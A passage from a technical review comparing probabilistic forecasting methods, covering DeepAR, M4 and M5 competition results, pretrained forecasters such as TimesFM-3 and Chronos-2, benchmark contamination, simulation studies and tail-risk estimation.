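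In Sabashvili's sales benchmark, which used ARIMA forecasts 12 months ahead, EnbPI and SPCI fell short of the 90% coverage target. Multi-step split conformal met it and had the best score on a measure that rewards both coverage and narrow intervals. ARIMA's own normal intervals came second and the adaptive method third. These results may not carry over to pretrained models. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) lists three further conformal methods that researchers had tested only on other kinds of forecaster.

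Most of these corrections apply to one future step at a time, so they don't give an interval for a week's total. A user who needs that interval can calibrate it using past errors in forecasts of the weekly total. This works for any quantity chosen in advance, but each new quantity needs its own set of past errors.

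## Do samplers trained on one dataset beat classical forecasters?

The broadest calibration studies tested pretrained models, but most deep samplers, including DeepAR, train on the dataset they will forecast. The best evidence that these samplers beat classical models comes from large collections of related sales series. The evidence is much weaker for short series and small collections, and several recent comparisons include no classical model.

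### DeepAR on car parts and Amazon sales

Salinas and colleagues compared DeepAR with classical models on three sets of sales data. The car-parts set has 1,046 monthly series, with 42 months for training and 8 for testing. The other two contain weekly sales of Amazon items, and their test period is the year after 7 September 2014.

The baselines included automatic exponential smoothing (ETS), a negative binomial autoregressive model, and a state space model for irregular demand that also uses known information about future dates. Two of DeepAR's three authors had helped develop the state space model, so it was probably a carefully chosen baseline. ETS was at a disadvantage because the researchers allowed only its additive versions, after the multiplicative ones ran into numerical problems on some series.

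The score is the quantile loss at the 50% and 90% levels, averaged over several forecasting periods and divided by the loss of the best earlier method, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Method | Car parts (1,046 series) | Amazon sample (39,700) | Amazon full set (534,884) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial autoregression | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| State space model | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ETS | 1.23 | 1.07 | 1.11 |
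| Recurrent network, Gaussian output | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| DeepAR | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The Gaussian network has the same architecture as DeepAR and also learned from all the series, but it never beat the best classical model. It differs from DeepAR in its output distribution, its simpler scaling method and its uniform sampling of training examples. So to beat the classical models, the network needed not only training on many series but also an output distribution suited to counts and a way to handle items of very different sizes.

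DeepAR's lead also depended heavily on the forecasting period. These are its losses on the full Amazon set, relative to the state space model:

| Quantity forecast | 50% quantile | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales in weeks 1–2 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Total sales in weeks 1–8 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Total sales in weeks 4–15 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Single weeks, average over weeks 1–33 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

DeepAR would have greatly helped a buyer who restocks every two weeks, but it would not have helped one whose supplier takes three weeks to deliver and who orders twelve weeks of stock at a time.

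Salinas and colleagues checked calibration on the smaller Amazon dataset by plotting, for each percentile of the forecast, the share of items whose sales fell below it. DeepAR's curve was closer overall to the ideal diagonal than the state space model's, but the paper does not report the size of the improvement or the width of the intervals. All the Amazon forecasts also start on the same date, so the half a million items go through the same Christmas season and are not independent tests.

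Training on many related series makes it possible to fit a network as large as DeepAR's Amazon version, which has roughly 300,000 weights. A single product with three years of weekly sales provides only 156 values. The Amazon data also includes items introduced only weeks before the forecast date. Learning from similar products should help most with these items, but the published results do not report accuracy for them separately. DeepAR's lead was smaller on the full set than on the sample, so more series did not guarantee a larger advantage.

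### A retest on 6,032 online shops

Jung, Kwak and colleagues (2020), in *A Worrying Analysis of Probabilistic Time-series Models for Sales Forecasting*, tested whether such results hold on new data with equal tuning. They used 1,725 days of daily sales from 6,032 shops on an e-commerce site to forecast seven days ahead, and repeated the test on ten separate weeks. Each neural model got 72 trials with different settings. The classical baseline was seasonal ARIMA (SARIMA), with every combination of orders from 0 to 2. The quantile loss is averaged over the 10% and 90% levels.

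| Model | Root mean squared error | Mean percentage error | Quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 72.2 | 26.7% | – |
| Linear regression | 73.2 | 30.0% | – |
| DeepAR | 76.7 | 28.4% | 0.132 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 79.1 | 31.8% | 0.165 |
| Deep state space model | 79.1 | 31.4% | 0.152 |
| Prophet | 82.2 | 41.5% | 0.194 |

Prophet is a regression model that adds up a trend and seasonal curves.

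The worry in the study's title is about point forecasts, on which a plain feed-forward network beat every probabilistic model. DeepAR had a lower error than the classical model, SARIMA, on both point measures, and its quantile loss was 20% lower. The feed-forward network produced no distribution, so the study does not show whether it would also have given better quantiles.

The data should have suited SARIMA. Jung and colleagues kept only shops with no zero-sales days from January 2019 onwards, which removed the sparse counts that ARIMA handles badly, and every shop had more than four years of history. DeepAR's lower quantile loss on this data is therefore stronger evidence in its favor than a lower loss on sparse sales would be.

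However, the study's design may have favoured DeepAR. It reports each model's best score on each measure, whichever settings produced it, which helps models with more settings to try. SARIMA also appears to have used the same orders for all shops, whereas automatic software chooses them for each series. The study does not report coverage.

The deep state space model did worse than DeepAR here. Jung and colleagues attribute this to its network, which sets the model's parameters from known inputs such as the day of the week and never receives the sales figures. Those inputs did not include shops' promotions or changes in popularity. DeepAR's accuracy, however, depended erratically on which past values it received as inputs.

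### Prediction intervals in the M4 competition

The researchers in the studies above chose and configured the baselines themselves. In a forecasting competition, each team tunes its own method and submits forecasts before the outcomes are released. The M competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, are the best known.

The M4 competition of 2018 used 100,000 series, mostly yearly, quarterly and monthly data from economics, finance, industry and demography. The shortest has 13 values. According to Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis (2020), in *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods*, 18 of the more than 50 valid entries supplied 95% prediction intervals. The University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page explains that the organizers ranked these by a scaled interval score. For an interval from L to U and an outcome y, the unscaled score is

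(U − L) + 40 × (the distance by which y falls outside the interval).

An interval from 10 to 20 scores 10, its width, if the outcome is 15. If the outcome is 22, which is 2 above the interval, the score is 10 + 40 × 2 = 90. The factor 40 is 2/0.05, where 0.05 is the intended miss rate. The score equals 40 times the sum of the quantile losses at the 2.5% and 97.5% levels, so the true quantiles minimize it on average. The organizers averaged the score over the horizon and divided it by the typical seasonal change in the series' history.

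Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent neural network. The runners-up combined seven statistical methods for their point forecasts, with weights learned by a machine learning algorithm. For their intervals, they used a far simpler approach, averaging the 95% bounds of three methods: repeating the last value, repeating the last season, and theta, a simple trend-based forecast (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2019, *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations*). This average used equal weights for every series and took second place.

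INSEAD's *Decision makers should rely on hybrid forecasting models* calls these the first two methods known to get 95% intervals right, and says that forecasting methods usually understate uncertainty considerably. Classical models have had this problem for decades. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* examined 1,001 series from that competition. For most methods, series and horizons, the share of values outside the intervals was about right on the data used for fitting but far too high on new data.

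M4 therefore supports neither purely statistical nor purely machine learning methods. The standard statistical intervals were typically too narrow, but an average of three such intervals was not. INSEAD also reports that all six pure machine learning entries performed poorly, and *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. The teams submitted only the two bounds at each step, so the competition did not test sample paths. It also predates most of the samplers covered here, and its series came from many unrelated sources, so a network trained across them has less to learn than one trained across a retailer's catalogue.

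### Walmart sales in the M5 competition

The M5 competition of 2020 matches DeepAR's intended use more closely. *The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021) describes 42,840 series of Walmart sales, from single products in single stores up to the total for all the stores in the data. Teams had to forecast nine quantiles of each series, from 0.5% to 99.5%. The data had many related series and many days with no sales, so a sampler with a count distribution should have suited it well.

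Gradient-boosted trees won instead. Such a model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. *Forecasting with trees* (2021) reports that such entries dominated the top ranks for both point forecasts and quantiles. The third-placed uncertainty entry, described in *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023), combined boosted trees with neural networks. Networks of DeepAR's type had their best result in the accuracy track, where the University of Nicosia's *M5 conference* page lists Sihyeon Seong and Yunho Jeon as third. Their entry averaged many such networks, but that track scored only point forecasts.

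A classical sampler placed sixth out of 909 teams in the uncertainty track. A team from the supply-chain software company Lokad built it, and *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (2021) describes the method. The model updates each product's expected sales by exponential smoothing and uses a negative binomial distribution for the next day's sales. Like DeepAR, it draws a value for that day, updates its state and moves on to the following day.

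This model has very few parameters. Minimize Regret's *Approach to Estimate Uncertainty Distributions of Walmart Sales* (2021) reports that the team chose the model's two smoothing parameters by grid search. The model estimated seasonal effects for each department of a store, so products in the same department shared them. It had the best result of any entry at the competition's most detailed level, single products in single stores. Lokad also describes the top six entries as very close, with the winner a few percent ahead.

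Lokad's result weakens the case that a neural network is what matters on this kind of data. Its model has no network but shares three of DeepAR's main advantages: a count distribution, sampled paths and seasonal patterns learned from related products. The two models were never compared under the same conditions, so the result does not show that Lokad's would beat a well-tuned DeepAR. One competition is also limited evidence for general conclusions. Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues point out in *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners* that earlier competitions had different winners, and they doubt that the success of complex methods in M5 will be repeated.

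### Many models with default settings

Few studies compare several kinds of deep sampler. Besher and colleagues do so on three datasets, scoring coverage, CRPS and running time separately. They trained each model once, using its software's default settings, and generated 100 sample paths from a single forecast date.

The experiment's results do not include the widths of the 95% intervals, but their average width cannot exceed the Winkler score, which is the M4 interval score without the scaling. The score is the average width plus a penalty for outcomes outside the intervals, so the two are equal only when the intervals contain every outcome.

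The largest test covers 963 road sensors over 24 hours. Times are in seconds on one graphics processor.

| Model | Coverage | CRPS | Winkler score | Training | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, quantile loss | 93% | 0.0077 | 0.097 | 170 | 0.3 |
| LSTM, engression | 95% | 0.0082 | 0.131 | 1,419 | 0.05 |
| TimeGrad | 95% | 0.0090 | 0.117 | 285 | 16.3 |
| DeepAR | 97% | 0.0157 | 0.196 | 121 | 0.2 |
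| DeepNPTS | 86% | 0.0163 | 0.182 | 22 | 1.4 |
| Transformer flow | 80% | 0.0250 | 0.347 | 391 | 26.8 |
| K²VAE | 89% | 0.0411 | 0.659 | 94 | 0.06 |

An ordinary recurrent network that outputs quantiles had the best CRPS and Winkler score. TimeGrad came close, but took about 50 times as long to forecast. K²VAE, which led the comparisons in its own paper, had the worst CRPS. Its settings may not have suited this dataset, and a single run is not enough to tell whether the model or its settings caused the poor score.

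The smallest test is a single series, the monthly number of airline passengers from 1949 to 1960, with the last year held out.

| Model | Outcomes inside the 95% interval | CRPS | Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNPTS | 11 of 12 | 16.1 | 130 |
| LSTM, conformal intervals | 11 of 12 | 24.2 | 166 |
| LSTM, engression | 7 of 12 | 31.9 | 511 |
| DeepAR | 10 of 12 | 39.7 | 359 |
| K²VAE | 12 of 12 | 46.2 | 826 |

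K²VAE's intervals contained every outcome because they were 826 wide on average, in a series whose highest value is 622. DeepAR's coverage is uninformative because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's intervals would miss two or more of twelve independent outcomes about 12% of the time.

Neither test includes ARIMA or exponential smoothing, and a simple calculation on the airline data, a standard textbook example, shows how much that matters. One can forecast each month of 1960 by taking the value for the same month of 1959 and adding 47, the average increase over the same month of 1958. These forecasts are off by 13.3 on average. The CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error, so this rule scores 13.3 without giving any probabilities. The best of the thirteen models in the experiment, the pretrained TimesFM 2.5, scored 15.5. The rule benefits from hindsight and from growth that happened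 to continue at the same pace. Still, a test in which such a simple rule beats every model is weak evidence about which model is best.

The third dataset, daily COVID-19 cases in 11 Belgian provinces, does include an older statistical method, a Gaussian process. It had a CRPS of 499, compared with 48 for DeepAR and about 55 for TimeGrad and the transformer flow. Its intervals contained every outcome but were 7,381 cases wide. Its point forecasts were off by 119 cases on average, so the same forecasts with no uncertainty would have had a CRPS about a quarter as large. This suggests that the poor score reflects a badly configured spread more than a weakness of classical statistics. The two generative models, TimeGrad and the transformer flow, had the opposite problem, with 95% intervals that contained only 56% and 60% of outcomes. Besher and colleagues treat their results as illustrations,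 not as a general ranking.

### A baseline that needs no training

Manokhin (2026), in *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools*, tested how well a sampler can do without learning anything. His method is called CSP. Suppose the task is to forecast electricity use at 3 p.m. tomorrow. For each draw, CSP chooses at random between two sources:

- **A past value from the same hour**, with recent days more likely.
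- **Today's 3 p.m. value plus a past change.** If today's value is 50 and the load at some earlier hour was 6 higher than a day before, the draw is 56.

Manokhin's comparison was against DeepNPTS, a network that forecasts by sampling from the past values of a series and learns the probability of drawing each one. It used the six datasets from the paper that introduced DeepNPTS: electricity, exchange rates, solar power, taxi trips, traffic and Wikipedia views. The comparison also included NPTS, which draws past values according to fixed weights that favour recent ones, and a seasonal version of NPTS. CRPS is relative to the median of the six methods tested.

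| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Relative CRPS | Mean quantile loss | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 89% | 0.92 | 0.405 | 0.3 |
| Seasonal NPTS | 91% | 0.96 | 0.442 | 0.3 |
| NPTS | 95% | 1.43 | 0.438 | 0.4 |
| DeepNPTS | 66% | 1.26 | 0.388 | 153 |

DeepNPTS's misses were concentrated in some forecasts. In the worst tenth, its intervals contained at most 3% of the outcomes. Its mean quantile loss was still slightly better than CSP's, which is possible because that measure ignores the tails. NPTS had perfect average coverage but the worst CRPS, another case of calibration without sharpness.

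DeepNPTS was at a serious disadvantage because it is designed to learn from many related series, but Manokhin retrained it from scratch on each series, using ten series per dataset and no tuning. He says the full datasets would have exceeded his computing budget. The result therefore shows that DeepNPTS is a poor choice for single series under these settings, but it doesn't show how the network performs when trained on many related series. Even for single series the evidence is mixed, since a different implementation of DeepNPTS was the best of the newly trained models on the airline data. Manokhin also writes that CSP reached or exceeded 95% coverage on every dataset, which cannot be right if its average was 89%.

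Both the winner and the loser are nonparametric, meaning they build forecasts from observed values and assume no equation for the series. Manokhin deliberately left out ARIMA and exponential smoothing, so CSP's win does not show that those methods would win too. It does show that a new sampler needs to beat a seasonal rule that runs in seconds to justify its complexity. CSP draws each future step independently, so it cannot give the distribution of a weekly total.

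### Which data favour a sampler

Samplers trained on one dataset beat classical models most clearly on data with many related series, informative inputs and counts. Simpler models tend to do better on short or isolated series. For example, exponential smoothing beat DeepAR and the deep state space model on monthly tourism data, and it beat TSDiff on exchange rates.

A flexible network has little room to improve on a simple model of the right form, even when the series is short, and it has many more ways to go wrong. Suppose a series consists of 13 independent normal values, as many as the shortest series in M4. If an analyst uses their mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations as a 95% interval for the next value, the true coverage is about 92%. Estimating the two parameters from so little data therefore lowers coverage by only three percentage points. The network does better when the simple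 form is wrong and there is enough data to learn a better one, as with demand that becomes more uncertain before Christmas.

Even on large collections of sales series, samplers don't always beat other forecasters. M5 had all the features that favour DeepAR, yet boosted trees dominated the top ranks, and the best forecasts for single products in single stores came from a state space model with no network. DeepAR was originally compared with ETS, which assumes normal errors and learns from one item at a time, but not with boosted trees. Part of DeepAR's measured advantage may therefore come from pooling information across items and using a count distribution, which a classical model can also do.

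The choice of baseline can distort results in either direction. Salinas and colleagues tuned DeepAR's learning rate by hand for each dataset while ETS ran automatically, which favours the new model. Manokhin's single-series training and Besher and colleagues' default settings work against models that need tuning. Access to the outcomes is another risk. Wang and colleagues report that their interval method competes well with the best M4 entries, but caution that they made this comparison after the test data was public.

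A more informative test would give DeepAR and a state space model like Lokad's the same sales data, the same known inputs and the same number of tuning trials. It would start forecasts from many dates and report coverage alongside CRPS. Training DeepAR separately on 10, 1,000 and 100,000 of the series would show how many related series the network needs to outperform the state space model.

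## Do pretrained forecasters beat classical ones on unseen series?

Users of a pretrained forecaster don't need to supply a collection of related series. On public benchmarks, such models have far lower losses than automatic ARIMA. On newly simulated series, however, one of the best of them beat automatic ARIMA only slightly more often than it lost.

### What the public benchmarks show

The *GIFT-Eval* benchmark (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) has 97 forecasting tasks from 23 datasets, with data ranging from ten-second readings to yearly totals and horizons from 6 to 900 steps. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) has 100 tasks, 46 of them with covariates (extra series such as prices or weather that may help predict the target). TIME has 98 tasks from 50 new datasets covering 2020 to 2025.

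All three score nine quantiles of each future step, not whole paths. The table gives each model's average loss relative to the seasonal naive forecast, so 0.5 means half the naive forecast's loss. fev-bench publishes one minus this ratio as a "skill score". The ARIMA and DeepAR scores come from a July 2026 snapshot by Chen and Wang. The others come from *t0*, a 22 September 2026 report by Meyer, Sole and colleagues on a new pretrained forecaster.

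| Model | Type | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench | TIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | Baseline | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Automatic ARIMA | Classical | 0.912 | – | – |
| DeepAR, trained on each dataset | Sampler | 0.853 | – | – |
| Sundial | Pretrained sampler | 0.559 | 0.666 | 0.663 |
| Toto 1.0 | Pretrained sampler | 0.517 | 0.592 | 0.584 |
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained quantile forecaster | 0.485 | 0.527 | 0.556 |
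| Toto 2.0, largest version | Pretrained quantile forecaster | 0.476 | 0.556 | 0.539 |
| TimesFM-3 | Pretrained quantile forecaster | 0.456 | 0.513 | 0.536 |

The *t0* tables omit Chronos-T5 and the first Moirai, and the only classical model they include is seasonal naive. However, the *t0* report notes that pretrained forecasters consistently outperform statistical models on the public leaderboards.

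On GIFT-Eval, automatic ARIMA's loss is only 9% below that of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last season, while Chronos-2's loss is 47% below ARIMA's. Part of this gap may be artificial. Chen and Wang point out that when a statistical model exceeded the benchmark's time limit, the organizers substituted the seasonal naive result, and the published files do not show where. Each substitution sets the ratio of ARIMA's loss to the seasonal naive loss at 1. If half of ARIMA's results were substitutes, the geometric mean of its ratios on the remaining tasks would be 0.912², or 0.83, still far above Chronos-2's 0.485. About 87% of ARIMA's results would have to be substitutes for that mean to fall to 0.485.

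The two pretrained samplers in the table trail the quantile forecasters on all three benchmarks. On GIFT-Eval, the median forecasts of Sundial and Toto 1.0 have the same error relative to seasonal naive (0.750), but Sundial's quantile loss is 8% higher than Toto's, so its weakness is in the spread of its forecasts. This fits the calibration studies, which found that Sundial's intervals are much too narrow.

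Toto switched from outputting samples to outputting quantiles in version 2.0. The 22-million-parameter version of Toto 2.0 beats the 151-million-parameter Toto 1.0 on all three benchmarks, so size does not explain the improvement. The switch to quantiles may not explain it either, because the training method also changed. Models that output samples can also rank highly. Yao and colleagues report that one of them, PathFM, was second on fev-bench as of 26 September 2026.

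### Test data in the training corpus

A benchmark overstates a pretrained forecaster's accuracy on unseen series if the test data were part of its training data, a problem known as contamination. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the datasets behind 22 pretrained forecasters. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6%, or about 24, had never been used to train any of the models. One dataset of Australian electricity demand was training data for Lag-Llama but an unseen test set for Chronos and TimesFM. Overlaps are hard to detect because people rename, rescale and resample datasets before sharing them again. For example, one electricity dataset circulates as both "Electricity" and "ECL".

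An experiment by Aksu and colleagues suggests how much a model's measured error can fall when its training data overlaps with the test data. They compared a version of Moirai that had no such overlap with an earlier version that had an overlap of 0.1%. According to Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, the earlier version's mean percentage error was lower by 8 percentage points on short horizons, 15 on medium ones and 29 on long ones. The difference was 4 points for the smallest model and 34 for the largest, as one would expect if larger models memorize more.

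These figures are rough. The two versions' training collections differed in more than the overlap, and the averages cover only three datasets, one of them at two sampling rates. The table behind the averages lists six pairs of errors twice, under different datasets and horizons, which looks like a copying mistake.

Information can also leak from one series to another. A model that trains on German share prices from early 2020 learns the shape of the pandemic crash, which helps it predict American share prices for the same weeks. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues tested this by training a small transformer on 484 series, including seven share indices, and then forecasting the S&P 500, which was not among them. The seven indices stopped in December 2019 in one version and continued through 2020 in the other, where the extra data made up less than 1% of the training observations. Adding the 2020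 data lowered the average error during the crash from 217 to 190 index points, and the error fell in eight of ten runs. After the crash, the two versions had the same average error.

Each benchmark has some protection against direct overlap between training and test data. GIFT-Eval comes with a training collection that excludes its test data, though developers can add other sources. On fev-bench, if a model's developers list a task's dataset as training data, the model receives Chronos-Bolt's score for that task. TIME uses new datasets. These measures do not stop leakage between correlated series from the same period. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues therefore propose testing only on data newer than the latest training data of any model in the comparison.

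### A test on newly simulated series

In *Foundation or Formula*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) avoided contamination by generating their own test series. They compared classical methods with TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026. TimesFM-3 outputs nine quantiles for each future step rather than samples, so the study gives evidence about learned forecast distributions, but only indirect evidence about models that draw samples.

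The researchers fixed the data-generating processes, methods, measures and hypotheses on 8 September 2026, before producing any forecasts. They kept this protocol in their own archive rather than a registry, so the evidence for its date is their own file records. The nine processes include ordinary ARIMA and exponential smoothing processes, and three that neither family describes correctly: a sudden change of level, growth that flattens out, and sales with many zeros. They simulated 200 series from each process at each of four lengths, from 24 to 200 observations, which gives 36 scenarios and 7,200 series. The forecast horizon is 12 steps for every series.

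The classical methods received the true seasonal period, since an analyst usually knows that data are monthly. TimesFM-3 received only the past values. It cannot have trained on these series, but its training data include synthetic series, some of which may come from similar processes.

The main measure is the average absolute error of the point forecast, scaled by the typical change in the context. The table compares each method's error with that of the best method in the same scenario. The combination averages the forecasts from Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA.

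| Method | Scenarios won | Median ratio to best | Worst ratio to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 16 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 10 | 1.03 | 2.22 |
| Combination | 2 | 1.11 | 3.00 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 2 | 1.19 | 3.50 |
| Theta | 2 | 1.25 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 4 | 1.20 | 5.65 |

In direct comparisons, TimesFM-3 was significantly better than ARIMA in 11 scenarios and significantly worse in 9. It clearly beat every other classical method. Its main advantage in this test was that it never failed badly, which matters when forecasting thousands of different series without checking each one. It was also faster than ARIMA, taking 0.05 seconds to forecast one seasonal series on an ordinary processor, compared with 2.4 seconds for automatic ARIMA on a single core.

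Other pretrained forecasters were less robust. Their worst ratios were 2.18 for TimesFM 2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt. Of these, only TimesFM 2.5 did better than ARIMA on this measure, and only slightly.

The worst ratios also depend on which methods are compared. In a follow-up test with random parameters, the classical methods had to detect seasonality themselves, and ARIMA's worst ratio fell to 1.58, about the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55. The ratio fell because the best error in ARIMA's worst scenario rose, while ARIMA's own error stayed the same. With 24 observations there was too little data to test for seasonality, so the seasonal naive method lost the period that had made it the best method in that scenario.

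### When the right model has too little data

A model is correctly specified if its equation has the same form as the process that generated the data. It is estimable if there is enough data to select that form and determine its parameters. A correctly specified model is of little use if it isn't estimable. When Ebrahim and colleagues generated series of 24 monthly values from a seasonal exponential smoothing process, automatic exponential smoothing had an error of 3.03, compared with 1.14 for seasonal naive and 1.15 for TimesFM-3. The software never selected a seasonal model for these series.

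The selection criterion can explain this. The software minimizes a version of Akaike's criterion with an extra penalty for small samples. For k parameters and n observations, the total penalty is

2k + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1).

A monthly exponential smoothing model with trend and seasonality has 17 parameters, mostly starting values for the seasonal pattern, while the simplest model has 3. With 24 observations, their penalties are 136 and 7, so the seasonal model's errors would have to be about 15 times smaller to make up the difference. With 200 observations, its penalty is only 37. Seasonal naive avoids the problem because it repeats last year's values and has no parameters to estimate.

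With more data, the correct classical model has the advantage. On seasonal ARIMA series with at least four yearly cycles, automatic ARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's, and even seasonal naive beat TimesFM-3. The missing seasonal period does not seem to explain TimesFM-3's higher error, since adding the month of the year as a covariate increased that error in seven of eight seasonal scenarios.

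They also ran an ARIMA model that was given the true orders (p, d, q and their seasonal counterparts) and had to estimate only the coefficients. It beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 scenarios with ARIMA data. On the non-seasonal ARIMA series with 24 observations, having to choose the orders raised automatic ARIMA's error by 10% to 14%. Much of TimesFM-3's benefit on short series therefore comes from avoiding model selection, which an expert who recognizes the process would not need help with.

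### Intervals, level changes and irregular sales

TimesFM-3's 80% intervals covered between 80% and 83% of outcomes at each series length, averaged over the nine processes. In individual scenarios, coverage ranged from 58% to 92%. The typical gap between actual and stated coverage was 4.7 percentage points for TimesFM-3 and 6.6 for ARIMA. TimesFM-3 had the best 80% intervals in 22 of the 36 scenarios on a score that penalizes both misses and wide intervals. ARIMA's intervals covered 79% of outcomes on average, so this study did not find the excessively wide ARIMA intervals reported in *Beyond Accuracy*.

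Interval widths differed most when the series had a break in level, a jump of ten standard deviations of its noise about 70% of the way through the context. The classical 80% intervals covered 97% to 99.9% of outcomes. TimesFM-3's intervals covered 83% to 89% and were about half as wide, at 3.0 to 5.1 times the average one-step change in the context, against 4.8 to 10.4 for the classical methods. A classical model with one error variance for the whole series treats the jump as ordinary noise. With 24 observations, a single jump of this size roughly triples the variance of the month-to-month changes.

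When sales are irregular, a useless forecast can have a low absolute error. In the simulated process, a product sells in 30% of months and averages five units when it does, so the median month has no sales and the mean is 1.5 units. TimesFM-3 uses its median as the point forecast, and its absolute error was 22% to 27% lower than the best general-purpose classical method's. Forecasting zero every month had an even lower error, but a shop that followed this forecast would never restock. Using the average of TimesFM-3's nine quantiles as the point forecast removed nearly all of the median forecast's bias.

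TimesFM-3's quantile loss was also about 15% lower than that of the classical methods, whose normal distributions put probability on negative sales. But the quantiles of the product's own past sales did slightly better than TimesFM-3 at every length. Sales in this process are independent from month to month, which is ideal for such a simple benchmark.

TimesFM-3 was no longer robust over longer horizons. In an extra 48-step test that excluded the series with flattening growth, its worst ratio over steps 25 to 48 was 1.80, compared with 1.41 for ARIMA. On the longest of the excluded series, growth had already levelled off near 200 before the forecast began, but TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the last step and Chronos-2's fell to 146.

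### Checks on real data

Ebrahim and colleagues then tested the models on 1,000 long monthly series from the M4 competition, using the official 18-month test period. They scored point forecasts by the competition's main measure, which averages two errors, each relative to that of a seasonally adjusted naive forecast. TimesFM-3 scored 0.862, about the same as the entries ranked fifth to seventh in 2018. The four best entries scored between 0.831 and 0.849. The classical combination scored 0.868 and automatic ARIMA scored 0.891.

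Shortening the histories again made the classical models' parameters hard to estimate. When each method received only the last 24 months, TimesFM-3's error was 11% lower than ARIMA's and 5% lower than the combination's. With 48 months, TimesFM-3 and the combination were equally accurate.

The researchers also scored the quantiles, averaging over up to three forecast dates per series. TimesFM-3 had the lowest quantile loss of six methods, but it was only 3% below ARIMA's, and its 80% intervals covered 76% of outcomes. M4 monthly data are also part of GIFT-Eval, where pretrained models' overall loss is about half of ARIMA's. The GIFT-Eval gap therefore probably comes mainly from other tasks, such as high-frequency data and horizons of hundreds of steps, which the simulation study did not cover.

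M4 has been public since 2018, so pretrained models may have been trained on it. A further test forecast 101 monthly US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period later than TimesFM-3's documented training data. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average error, at 0.540, followed by TiRex and the classical combination at 0.556, and TimesFM-3 at 0.607. The differences were not statistically significant. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average error because it extended a recent movement too far, such as the interest-rate cuts of 2024. All 101 forecasts cover the same 18 months, so they amount to far fewer than 101 independent tests.

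### Comparisons with vector autoregressions

The classical methods in these tests forecast each series separately. Economists often use a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts every series from recent values of all of them:

y(t) = v + A₁y(t−1) + … + A_L y(t−L) + ε(t).

Here y(t) is a list of p values, v is a list of constants and each A is a p × p table of weights. With normally distributed shocks and fixed parameters, a VAR gives a joint normal distribution for all series and all future steps. A VAR with L lags has p²L weights, so three series with 24 lags need 216 weights, and 100 series with 12 lags need 120,000. Large VARs therefore need restrictions, such as the LASSO, a penalty that sets many weights to zero.

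Chen and Wang compared a LASSO regression of this kind with two small transformers on forecasts of US inflation, industrial production and interest rates from 2020 to 2024, up to 12 months ahead. Relative to repeating the latest value, the average error was 0.795 for the LASSO and 0.926 and 0.987 for the transformers. The transformer that averaged 0.987 had lower errors than the LASSO in seven of eight comparisons on inflation and production, but much larger errors on interest rates.

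This comparison is weak evidence about pretrained forecasters because its transformers had fewer than 3,000 weights each and no pretraining, and it scored only point forecasts. Ebrahim and colleagues did not include a VAR and ran TimesFM-3 on one series at a time, although it can process several together. A direct test would give a pretrained forecaster and a restricted VAR the same group of economic series and score their full forecast distributions on outcomes from after the pretrained model's training cutoff.

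## How do they handle extremes and changing volatility?

Most of the benchmarks covered so far score quantiles from 10% to 90%, which leaves out the outcomes that matter most to a risk manager. Banks forecast Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss that the next day's loss should exceed with a probability of, say, 1%. Extremes are hard for a sampler to model because the training data contain so few. As Goel, Pasricha and Kanniainen (2024) note in *Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting*, 20 years of daily returns give only about 5,000 observations, so about 50 lie beyond the 1% quantile. The size of a typical daily move also changes from month to month. GARCH was designed for this kind of data and has only a handful of parameters to estimate.

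### Rare events in a finite set of paths

With 100 independent paths, the chance that none exceeds the true 99th percentile is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. It takes 299 paths for a 95% chance that at least one does. If a user takes the lowest of 100 simulated returns as the 1% quantile, the model's probability of a lower return is 1% on average, but one time in ten it is under 0.05% or over 3%. With 10,000 paths, the standard error of this probability falls to 0.1 percentage points.

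Generating more paths removes only the sampling error. Huang and colleagues trained networks on 0.1 nanoseconds of molecular simulation and used them to generate more series. This made their estimates as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.5 nanoseconds of real simulation, but beyond a certain number, more series brought no improvement. They measured correlations over time, not tails. The limit is probably tighter for tails because the training data contain so few examples of them.

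### Why Gaussian noise gives thin tails

GANs, flows and diffusion models all turn noise, usually Gaussian, into data. Suppose that the function g that does this has a slope of at most L. Then |g(z) − g(0)| ≤ L|z|, so an output beyond x requires a noise value beyond (x − |g(0)|)/L:

P( |g(z)| > x ) ≤ P( |z| > (x − |g(0)|)/L ).

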